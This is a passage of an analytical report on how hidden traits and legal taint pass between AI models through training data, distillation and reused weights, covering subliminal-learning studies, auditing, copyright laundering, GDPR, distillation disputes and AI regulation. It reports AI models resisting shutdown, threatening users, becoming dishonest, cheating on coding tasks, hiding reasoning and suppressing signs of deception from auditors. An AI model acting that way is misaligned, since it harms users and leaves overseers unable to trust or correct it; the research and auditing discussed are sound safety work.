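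The replication also supports the claim that the traits are hard to see. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at telling a panda-loving teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 0.5. But van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat the main experiments on GPT-4.1, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, whose *rank* limits how complicated a change it can make. In the paper's experiments, preferences usually passed most strongly at intermediate ranks and weakly at very low or very high ones. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

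They also found that the effect depended on the prompt. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen2.5's default opening prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% without it.

If Nief and colleagues are right, a developer that trains all of a model's weights may face little risk from a hidden preference. This is compatible with the theorem, since a guaranteed nudge can be too small to notice. But their title claims more than their experiments establish. They tested preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, not misalignment, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tuned the GPT models. Sensitivity to the prompt isn't entirely reassuring either, because a tester who left out the default prompt would have concluded that the student that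 preferred wolves was nearly normal.

Developers seldom train models on lists of random numbers, so Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tried ordinary sentences. A teacher model prompted to love a certain animal paraphrased sentences about other subjects, and another model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a student model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for the teacher's animal by 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The increase was only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and owls showed no reliable effect.

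The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased sentences that attacked dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies". Training on these paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points more than training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same attacks. Gisler and colleagues conclude that inspecting the content isn't enough, but that developers may be able to protect themselves by tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. The teachers and students were all copies of GPT-4.1 nano, so the study provides no evidence that preferences spread between unrelated models.

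### Auditing the data

Other side effects of training do transfer between unrelated models. Researchers have known since 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with code. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for datasets that have such side effects but look ordinary.

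Researchers found 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Between them, the datasets produce eight side effects in models trained on them, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies. The researchers found the datasets using one small model, then trained five others on them. In 72% of cases, the side effect appeared in all five.

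They also measured how well people can predict these effects. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Many datasets produced several, so Ye and colleagues scored the guesses in two ways:

| Who guessed | Named any behaviour the dataset produced | Named the behaviour the search was aiming for |
|---|---|---|
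| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The more generous scoring overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol did. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of 67% of the datasets. Giving that answer every time, without reading any of the datasets, would have scored slightly better than the researchers did. On the stricter scoring, the model still did far better than people, but it missed the intended behaviour in more than 40% of the datasets.

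Real audits would be harder in some ways. A developer's training data is far larger than 150 entries, and an auditor wouldn't have a list of eight possible side effects. But Ye and colleagues searched for deceptive-looking cases, which may be rare in ordinary data. Many of the effects were also modest, and some didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the training on the same dataset.

### What a record adds to testing

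A training record can show who or what wrote the data, which isn't visible in the data itself. People can't reliably tell a misaligned model's list of numbers from a normal model's. A developer that knows which model wrote the list can test that model directly and check whether it shares a base model with the model trained on the list. The *Nature* paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour.

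A record can also help testers decide which traits to test for. Suppose a tester can run 3,000 tests and is worried about 100 possible traits. Thirty tests for each trait would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If the record names a teacher model that researchers have since caught cheating on coding tasks, the tester can use all 3,000 tests to check for cheating and rule out rates above about 0.1%.

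But a record is useful only to someone who can interpret it. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered after deployment. Anthropic had the dataset all along but didn't foresee the effect. The record helped afterwards, because the company could trace the dishonesty to the dataset and use what it learned to improve the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

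### Whether better tools could replace the record

People who judge only the finished system have a strong reply. Training affects a model's future behaviour by changing its weights, so someone who could read everything in the weights would not need the model's history as evidence about safety.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a step in that direction. Anthropic's tool detected suspicions that Mythos Preview hadn't written down. Ye and colleagues cite methods of examining a model's weights to identify behaviour it learned from data the auditor has never seen. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues recommend monitoring models' internal mechanisms. But finding a trait that nobody has thought of is much harder than finding a known one, and Anthropic's two methods of detecting recognition often disagreed even though the researchers knew what they were looking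 for.

Developers can also make tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating its deployment on the company's own coding work. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose repeating test tasks in realistic settings and removing possible clues one at a time to see which change the model's behaviour. This could greatly reduce the problem of models recognising tests. It would help less with hidden traits, because testers would still have to ask the right question and, as the wolf experiment suggests, use the right prompt.

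In practice, outsiders can't examine the weights of most commercial models without the developer's help, and a developer willing to give them access could also share its training records.

Even with a good detection method, an auditor who finds no sign of deception inside a model needs to know whether the developer rewarded the model for showing none. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that once a method is public, a developer's training can teach a model to suppress the signs auditors look for without removing the behaviour behind them. Anthropic's chain-of-thought errors created the same risk for auditors who read a model's reasoning. Information about such rewards is far less to ask for than a complete history of the training data, but the auditor can't count on finding it in the finished model.

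## Does the fault pass to successor models?

An auditor who obtains a model's training records will often find that it was built from another model. Developers start new models from the weights of old ones and train small models on the answers of large ones. Suppose a court rules that the developer of Model P, the twin trained on pirated books, infringed copyright by training it, and the developer withdraws the model. By then a second company has built Model Q from Model P, and a third has built Model R from Model Q. Someone has to decide whether people may keep using Q and R.

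### Four ways to build on an earlier model

A developer can *reuse weights* by training an old model further to make a new one, or by merging the weights of two models. If the old model had memorised a novel, the new one may contain it too, unless the further training overwrote it. Unwanted behaviours can persist in the same way.

*Distillation*, which trains a student model only on a teacher model's answers, can pass on a training fault without passing on pirated text. A pirated novel reaches the student only if the teacher reproduces it, and most models reproduce very little of most books. Habits can pass to the student more easily. When both models share a base model, the student sometimes picks up the teacher's hidden preferences from nothing but lists of numbers the teacher generated.

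A developer that distils a model has chosen which model to train from. *Synthetic data*, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, may however reach a developer through several intermediaries. A company that buys a million worked mathematics problems may not know which model wrote them, so whether the fault passes to its own model depends partly on what the company could have found out.

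Lastly, a developer may *reuse methods or revenue*. The case for inherited taint is weakest here, though the law sometimes covers such reuse. Lemley notes that trade secret law protects "negative know-how", the knowledge that an approach doesn't work. By analogy, a company that learned which methods fail by training Model P has saved itself some expensive mistakes. But that knowledge contains nothing the authors wrote, and the company could have learned most of it by training on licensed books.

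A patent owner can sometimes recover damages for the case sold with an infringing phone, but not for the next phone the customer buys from the same maker. On that reasoning, a new model isn't tainted just because Model P's earnings paid for it. People who hold the debt view would still say the company should have paid the authors before it spent the money.

### Illegally obtained evidence

The "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule in American criminal law is the best-developed legal answer to how far a wrong spreads. Babcock's *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree* gives the example of police who find the key to a safe-deposit box during an illegal search. Prosecutors may not use the key or anything incriminating in the box as evidence. The rule is meant to keep the state from gaining anything by violating people's rights.

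Courts don't exclude everything that follows from an illegal search, however. They recognise three limits:

- **Independent source.** The police also obtained the evidence by a route that owed nothing to the violation. Farb, in *The Independent Source Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, describes a case in which officers had taken a juvenile's fingerprints unlawfully. A court allowed prints taken under a later order, because the information behind that order didn't come from the first set.
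- **Inevitable discovery.** The police would have found the evidence lawfully anyway. The leading case, which Farb, in *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, traces to 1984, is *Nix v. Williams*. A detective improperly got a murder suspect to lead officers to the body of a ten-year-old girl, but searchers were already closing in on the spot. Prosecutors don't have to prove that discovery was certain. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Inevitable Discovery Independent Source* puts the standard at a reasonably strong probability.
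- **Attenuation.** The link between the violation and the evidence has become too weak to matter. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), a man whom officers had arrested unlawfully went home, came back voluntarily several days later and made a statement. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use it.

The textbook chapter *§ 20.07 "Fruit of the Poisonous Tree" Doctrine* notes that evidence from an independent source isn't fruit, while the other two limits allow the use of evidence that is fruit. Attenuation shows that causation alone isn't enough to exclude evidence. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree* explains that the Supreme Court has consistently rejected a "but for" rule, which would exclude any evidence the police would not have found without the violation.

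The exclusionary rule exists to discipline the police, and nobody receives money when a court excludes evidence. A similar rule for AI would usually give one private party money from another, or control over the other's product. It would also affect customers who had no part in the piracy. These differences are a reason to expect more exceptions for AI models than for evidence.

### Mukherjee and Chang's rule for AI

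An author suing for copyright infringement normally has to show that the defendant had access to the book and produced something substantially similar. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, argue that proving this becomes practically impossible after a few generations of models. A developer can train one model on copyrighted books, filter its outputs to remove obvious copying, and train the next model on what remains. They call this "copyright laundering". An author suing over Model R would have to prove what was in Model P's training data and then trace it through two more rounds of training, using records that belong to other people.

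Their proposal adapts the poisonous-tree rule in five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A court finds that a developer infringed copyright in training a model, and that neither fair use nor any other defence excuses it.
2. **Derivation.** The author offers initial evidence that a later model is "principally derived" from the infringing one. It counts if the developer started from the earlier model's weights, merged them into the new model, distilled the earlier model or relied materially on its synthetic data. Courts look at how important the inherited material is as well as how much of it there is.
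3. **Presumption.** The court then presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to show otherwise.
4. **Rebuttal.** The developer can prove a clean lineage, meaning that the model has an independent and lawful training history. Or it can prove that it has purged the taint, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by unlearning that independent auditors have verified.
5. **Remedies.** If the developer proves neither, the court chooses from a ladder. It can order the developer to disable the affected part of the model or keep the model off the market for a time, or it can award royalties or profits. It orders destruction only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement.

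The third step matters most, because only the developer has the records. Mukherjee and Chang point to a US patent rule for manufacturing processes that outsiders can't inspect. Once the patent owner makes an initial showing, the manufacturer has to prove that it used a different process.

### One lineage of three models

Suppose Model P wrote 60% of the text used to train Model Q. The third company then started Model R from Model Q's weights and trained it further on 200,000 properly licensed medical letters.

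A novelist whose book was in Model P's training data sues the company behind Model Q. She might learn about the 60% from the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. Once she has shown that figure, the company must produce what Mukherjee and Chang call a "Provenance Packet", which includes digital fingerprints of every dataset, the licences and a chart showing which saved version of the model came from which. To protect trade secrets, only her outside lawyers and experts may see it. If the documents don't settle the matter, the court can appoint a neutral expert to test the model.

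The company can't use the packet to prove a clean lineage, because the packet will show that Model Q was trained on Model P's outputs. So the company has to retrain Model Q without those outputs or remove their influence. If it does neither, and licensing the books would have taken eight months, a court could keep Model Q off the market for that long. The court could instead let the company keep selling Model Q and pay a royalty.

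Model R's developer is in a more awkward position. Model R counts as principally derived because it started from Model Q's weights, but its developer doesn't have the data to rebuild Model Q. The developer would have to wait for a clean version of Model Q or start again from a different model, and it may never have heard of Model P. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts reduce damages for innocent developers and consider people who rely on the model.

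Longer chains expose a weakness in the second step. Suppose each developer takes 60% of its text from the previous model and the rest from clean sources. About 36% of the third model's text then descends from the first, and only about 1% of the tenth's does. But Mukherjee and Chang count reliance on any tainted predecessor, so the tenth model carries the same presumption as the second. A criminal court might well consider so weak a link attenuated. Mukherjee and Chang have a reason to treat distance differently, because a launderer adds generations precisely to create it. Still, it would be fairer to ask how much of a model traces back to the original infringement, at least where the developers' records show this.

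Their two ways to rebut the presumption correspond to independent source and, more loosely, attenuation, but neither covers inevitable discovery. Model Q's company might show that a licensed model could have written equally good training text for slightly more money. That wouldn't clear Model Q, but it should shorten any delay, because if the licensed text was available a month later, the company gained only a month.

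An earlier finding of infringement may also be hard to obtain or to use against a successor. Mukherjee and Chang expect later plaintiffs to rely on such a finding instead of proving the infringement again, but this works only against the same developer or someone closely tied to it. Model Q's company took no part in the case against Model P, so it could dispute the finding, and the parties would have to argue again about a model that company didn't build. A developer can also settle before any final ruling, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*. Mukherjee and Chang's main example of a finding that would count is the ruling against ROSS, which the Third Circuit has since upheld. But ROSS's search engine wasn't generative, so it wrote no text for a successor to train on.

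### Lemley's objection

Lemley's test depends on how much value the later maker added, whether the infringement was deliberate and how hard it was to detect. Model R is close to the product he wants to protect, because its value to a hospital comes largely from the licensed letters and its company didn't knowingly infringe anything. He also warns that the law can't easily deter accidental infringement without deterring legitimate business too. A small company might avoid open models if any of them could turn out to derive from a tainted model.

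Mukherjee and Chang reply that his test doesn't work for chains of models. They argue that nobody can attribute a state of mind to automated training pipelines, that infringement becomes very hard to detect, and that estimating what each generation contributed is speculation.

The argument about states of mind is weak. A pipeline may run automatically, but somebody at Model Q's company chose to fill it with Model P's outputs, and that person's emails may show what they knew. The argument about detection is better, but it doesn't count against Lemley. He thinks difficulty of detection justifies stronger remedies, and that it partly explains why trade secret law already reaches further than copyright.

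Their point about valuation is fair, but their rule only postpones the problem, because a court that awards profits still has to separate what came from the infringement from what the later developer added. Copyright law makes the defendant prove that division, which decides who loses when the evidence is unclear but doesn't supply a figure.

The two approaches are more compatible than either side suggests. Having to produce its records is a fairly small burden on an honest company, and the author has no other way to get them. A court can then use Lemley's factors to choose the remedy. If Model Q's company knew about the piracy, the court might delay its product and make it pay. Model R's company might owe a small royalty or nothing.

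### The Austrian address case

European regulators have faced the same problem with personal data. AZ Direct, an Austrian address publisher, was allowed to share people's names, addresses and dates of birth only for advertising, but it passed them to CRIF, a credit reference agency, which used them to calculate credit scores. MediaLaws' *Tainted Training Data and AI* describes what happened next.

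In March 2023, Austria's data protection authority found that CRIF had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It reasoned that AZ Direct's unlawful transfer made everything CRIF did with the data unlawful too. On this theory of *cascading unlawfulness*, nobody who later received the data could ever use it lawfully, even with their own justification.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court did not follow that reasoning. It judged the two companies separately and found both in breach, AZ Direct for sharing the data beyond its permitted purpose and CRIF for using it without a legal basis. CRIF lost under both approaches, but a company that received unlawfully shared data, which would always lose under the authority's theory, might win under the court's approach if it had its own valid legal basis for using the data.

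The case did not involve AI, but applying a strict cascade to AI models would be drastic. One unlawfully collected address in a training set could make a model, and perhaps every model built from it, permanently unusable. Wilf-Townsend's complaint about the "no bad bytes" rule would apply to every generation of models.

### The EDPB's three scenarios

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, dealt with AI directly in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considered what should happen when someone develops a model by processing personal data unlawfully, and distinguished three situations:

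- **The model retains personal data, and the same organisation uses it.** Authorities decide case by case how far the earlier breach affects the later use. If they order the organisation to delete the data, it can't go on using that data in the model. If it justifies the later use by its own "legitimate interest", the earlier breach counts against it.
- **The model retains personal data, and a different organisation uses it.** Authorities ask whether the second organisation made an appropriate effort to find out if the developer had acted unlawfully.
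- **The developer has made the model anonymous.** If running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect its operation. The developer has to demonstrate this, not merely assert it. The chance of getting anyone's data out of the model, by deliberate extraction or ordinary questions, must be insignificant.

In the second situation, the organisation has to check whether an authority or court has found an infringement and where the data came from, including whether someone had leaked it. The depth of the check depends on the risk to the people whose data went into the model. A company that lets the public ask a model about named individuals would need to look harder than one that uses it to sort invoices. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat that declaration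 as conclusive.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright concludes that companies may be unable to use a model lawfully if its developer broke the law, even when the developer is an outside supplier. MediaLaws adds that a contractual promise from the supplier isn't enough. This is sensible, since otherwise a company could protect itself by never asking how a model was developed. But a small business can't inspect a large developer's training data, so it may only be able to read the published documents and search for rulings.

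Authorities can also fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB mentions that retraining might make erasure unnecessary. Some countries are stricter. Under Italy's data protection code, for example, nobody may use data processed in breach of the rules, which is closer to the Austrian authority's cascade.

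The EDPB was writing about organisations that use a model, but its reasoning extends naturally to those that build another model from it. Suppose that Model P had memorised a thousand people's medical histories. A successor that started from its weights might still hold them. Model Q, which was trained only on Model P's outputs, would hold only the histories that appeared in those outputs. If none did, Model Q could be clean under the EDPB's approach, which depends on whether the data is still in the model, but tainted under Mukherjee and Chang's, which depends on what the model was derived from. The EDPB's approach makes sense if the main worry about personal data is that somebody will see or use it, whereas an author may also object to a company profiting from a book that no longer appears anywhere in the model.

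### Inheritance by contract

A developer can also set conditions that the next developer must accept to use its model. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade anyone to use the model's outputs to improve other large language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allows this, but requires anyone who releases a model trained on those outputs to begin its name with "Llama". Companies that offer models only through their own services commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

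Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. If a customer breaks a developer's terms by posting a million of a model's answers online, a stranger who trains on those answers is not bound by the terms. A copyright owner can sue a stranger, but US law requires a human author, so text that a model writes on its own generally has no copyright owner. The copyright status of weights is also unsettled. A ban on training may therefore be enforceable against the first developer in a chain but not against the next.

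In 2026, disputes over such terms entered international politics. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company said this breached its terms of service and regional access restrictions. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs.

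In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at more than 150 million exchanges between May and July, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. That month the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of making distillation campaigns the core of their development strategy. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

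China's Commerce Ministry called the US allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that Washington applies a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

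The ministry's argument doesn't answer Anthropic's main complaint, which is about fake accounts and broken terms. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and says that developers routinely distil their own models, but using a neutral technique doesn't excuse that conduct. Anthropic's counts of exchanges, however, don't show how much Claude contributed to the resulting models. If each of the 150 million exchanges supplied 1,000 tokens, they would make up about 1% of a training set of 15 trillion. That share could still matter a great deal if the exchanges taught the model to reason or write code, but only Alibaba's training records could show whether they did.

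Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding their own users' conversations to Claude, some containing sensitive information, and training on the replies. It said Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. If this is true, those users have a complaint whether or not distillation itself is legitimate, and an organisation using the resulting models in Europe would have reason to check how they were trained.

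### Whether a developer can object to distillation

Many developers train on books and web pages without permission and defend this as fair use. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations against the three companies and asked where industry standard practice begins. A novelist might ask why a company may learn from her book without permission when nobody may do the same with the company's model.

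The answer depends on why the developer objects to a rival copying its model's answers. If it says that training on someone's work without consent is theft, it condemns its own training too. If it defends its own training by saying that learning takes nothing from the owner, the same defense applies to the rival, because Claude still works after its answers are copied, just as a novelist still has her novel.

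A complaint about deception is easier to defend. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names, after agreeing not to train a rival, has lied and broken a promise, while someone who reads a public web page usually has done neither. But this distinction helps only developers that respected the conditions they encountered. Many websites have terms that forbid scraping, and some novels carry a notice against AI training. A company that ignored those because nobody had clicked "I agree" can still say it never made a promise, but it can hardly claim to respect other people's terms. A company that downloaded books from a pirate site is in an even worse position.

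Developers can also appeal to competition. In the ROSS case, the court faulted the company for copying Westlaw's headnotes to build a product for the same customers. Training a rival assistant on Claude's answers seems closer to that copying than training Claude on a cookbook does. This position is consistent, but developers who take it must also accept that authors have a serious complaint when models write books that compete with theirs.

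Anthropic also objects that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. If that is right, it is a good reason to prevent such distillation even if Anthropic has no moral claim to its models' outputs. But this objection is about what the new model might do, so it would apply equally to a company that trained a model from scratch without safeguards, and it wouldn't apply to one that distilled Claude without permission and then added excellent safeguards.

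A developer can defend its own unlicensed training and still condemn distillation, provided its objection rests on deception, broken promises, competition or danger rather than on a right to control learning. Even a hypocritical developer may be right that its rivals lied to it. By the same test, a company that calls distillation ordinary learning would find it hard to object when someone distils its own models.

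Mukherjee and Chang's rule would not help an accuser like Anthropic, because it protects authors and requires a finding that the teacher model's own training was unlawful. If a court made such a finding about a leading model, its developer would be liable first, and authors could then pursue the companies that had distilled it.

### Faults that broke no law

A training fault may not legally wrong anyone. If a developer accidentally rewards a model for hiding its reasoning, no author is owed payment and no court will supply Mukherjee and Chang's trigger. The only good reason to rebuild a successor in such a case is that the fault might cause harm.

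A developer that reuses its training methods passes on almost nothing of a pirated book to the next model, but it can pass on a fault in those methods intact. If a reward system contains an error and the developer uses it again, the next model may learn the same bad behavior even though it shares no weights with the last. Rebuilding the model would waste money unless the developer first corrected the reward system.

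If the fault is passed on through the weights, the decision to rebuild depends on how much testing can reveal. In the earlier example of a model that may have learned to cheat, testers searched its reasoning and found nothing. The remaining chance of cheating was 2% if the reasoning was honest and 8% if training had taught the model to hide such plans. Suppose that cheating would cause $1 billion of harm, and that a complete rebuild would cost $50 million and remove the fault. The expected harm is about $20 million in the first case and $80 million in the second, so a rebuild is worth the money only in the second. A fault that makes tests less reliable is therefore a better reason to rebuild than one that testers can look for directly.

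A complete rebuild is often unnecessary. Anthropic's chain-of-thought errors happened during reinforcement learning, after the expensive pretraining. A developer with a similar problem could return to a version saved before the error and repeat only the later training. If that cost $10 million, it would be worth doing in both cases. A company that downloaded the finished weights can't do this unless the original developer also shares the earlier version.

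A developer that knows about a fault before training a successor can usually choose an unaffected starting point or teacher with little extra effort, and it should do so even if the chance of harm is small. Once it has spent months training the successor, it needs stronger evidence to justify discarding that work.

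## What permits and disclosure laws should examine

When a developer finds a fault in one of its models, outsiders usually can't tell whether it built the next one from a cleaner starting point. A law can change that by making the developer disclose how it built a model, by letting officials test the finished model, or both. A *permit* system is stricter, because the developer may not train or release the model until the government approves.

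### Regulating the crop or the technique

Governments have faced a similar choice with genetically modified crops since the 1980s. A regulator that looks at the product would treat two identical maize plants alike, even if one came from ordinary breeding and the other from a laboratory, while a regulator that looks at the technique would apply stricter rules to the laboratory's plant. People usually cite the United States as an example of the first approach and the European Union as an example of the second. In practice, American rules have long mixed both approaches, and by 2026 the United States had moved partly toward regulating the technique and the European Union partly toward regulating the product.

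The US Department of Agriculture gets its authority over engineered plants from a law about plant pests. The law's central provision forbids anyone to import a plant pest or move it between states without authorisation (Federal Register, 2026). The department therefore regulated an engineered plant mainly if its developer had made it using a plant pest, such as the soil bacterium that often carries new genes into plant cells. Developers could avoid the rules by changing their tools. In 2011 the department decided it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass because its maker had put the genes in with a gene gun.

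In 2020 the department adopted a rule that depended more on the plant itself. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and that were unlikely to pose a greater pest risk, and it required risk-based screening for other plants. A federal court struck the rule down in December 2024. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*, this restored the older system, which depends largely on whether the developer used a plant pest. In May 2026 the department asked the public how it should regulate engineered organisms.

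Europe has moved the other way. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that gene-edited plants fell under the strict rules for genetically modified organisms. The Parliament adopted a replacement in June 2026, and Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes it as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics rather than how they were made. The law creates two categories, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding, and once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. The new rules won't apply until 2028.

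Supporters of product rules can argue that Europe now agrees with them, and that the lawn grass shows how a rule about technique can miss a plant whose effects in the field would be the same. But the European law follows the product principle only in part. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, list organic production among the reform's remaining limits. Organic farmers may not grow even NGT-1 plants, because their customers care about the method. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports the complaint from critics of the reform that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Shops won't have to label food made from NGT-1 plants, so shoppers who object to gene editing will find it harder to avoid.

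The comparison supports a safety rule based on the plant and a separate labelling rule based on the method. It gives the product view less support when the product is an AI model. A laboratory can sequence a plant's genome and compare it with those of conventional varieties, so officials can verify that the plant belongs in the first category. Nobody can yet work out everything an AI model will do from its weights, even with full access to them. Until someone can, an AI safety regulator has a reason to ask how the product was made that a crop regulator may not have.

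### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both the process and the product. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect the opt-outs that owners attach to their work. The policy must cover training that took place outside the EU, so a developer can't avoid this duty by training in a country with looser rules.

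The summary is much less detailed than an author might hope. In the Commission's template, developers report the main datasets, the kinds of data they licensed or collected from users, and any use of text written by other models. For web pages, they list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from each. A developer that crawled ten million sites would name one million, and a novelist's website with fifty pages would probably not be among them. Developers can also report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens and so covers both a model trained on two billion tokens and one trained on two trillion.

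The Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by having people attack it to find weaknesses, and must reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold measures the process but is meant to identify powerful products. Like the American rule about plant pests, it can miss cases. For example, a developer might use far less computing to distil a strong model into a smaller one that falls below the threshold but keeps many of the same abilities.

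The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, well below what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in *Bartz*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

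Under the Act's preamble, however, the Commission should check whether a developer has met its duties without assessing the training data work by work for copyright. Model P's developer might break the Act by having no serious copyright policy, but a novelist would still have to sue to get paid. She might have reason to if the published summary names a pirate site.

A narrower disclosure law in California, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a description of their training data. The description must say whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law doesn't require anyone to test the model.

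### Permits, blocking powers and Anthropic's draft

The United States has no general federal permit for AI models, but members of Congress proposed several kinds of control in 2025 and 2026.

| Proposal | What officials or evaluators would look at | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Dangerous behaviour in tests run by the Department of Energy | Daily fines for developers that don't take part |
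| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Published model descriptions, risk management, independent audits and incident reports | Easier for the government than under Anthropic's draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Plans before development, then the model at every later stage | A new department, by withholding approval |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked October 2026) | The model and the developer's practices, checked by independent evaluators | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |

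The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to a full permit system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, says the bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had set up rules and review processes. Developers would then submit plans before starting development and need final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the agency's head would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure and could adjust the definition of "advanced"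 AI over time. Individuals who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

A regulator who reviews a plan before training has no model to test, so the first approval would have to depend on the process: the proposed data, the safeguards and the developer's record. The second approval could also draw on tests of the model. This sequence uses both kinds of evidence well, but it gives one department a great deal of power over an industry.

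Other proposals apply only once there is a model to examine. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, as summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and a developer that refused to take part would owe at least $1 million a day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes FRONTIER Act requirements that increase with the developer's size. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a separate Senate draft that combines a legal duty of care with a power to block unsafe models.

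Anthropic's draft is the most cautious about government power. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out, the government could block a model only if four conditions held:

1. The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
2. It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
3. It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
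4. The Commerce Department persuades a federal court of all this.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers' models and practices and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

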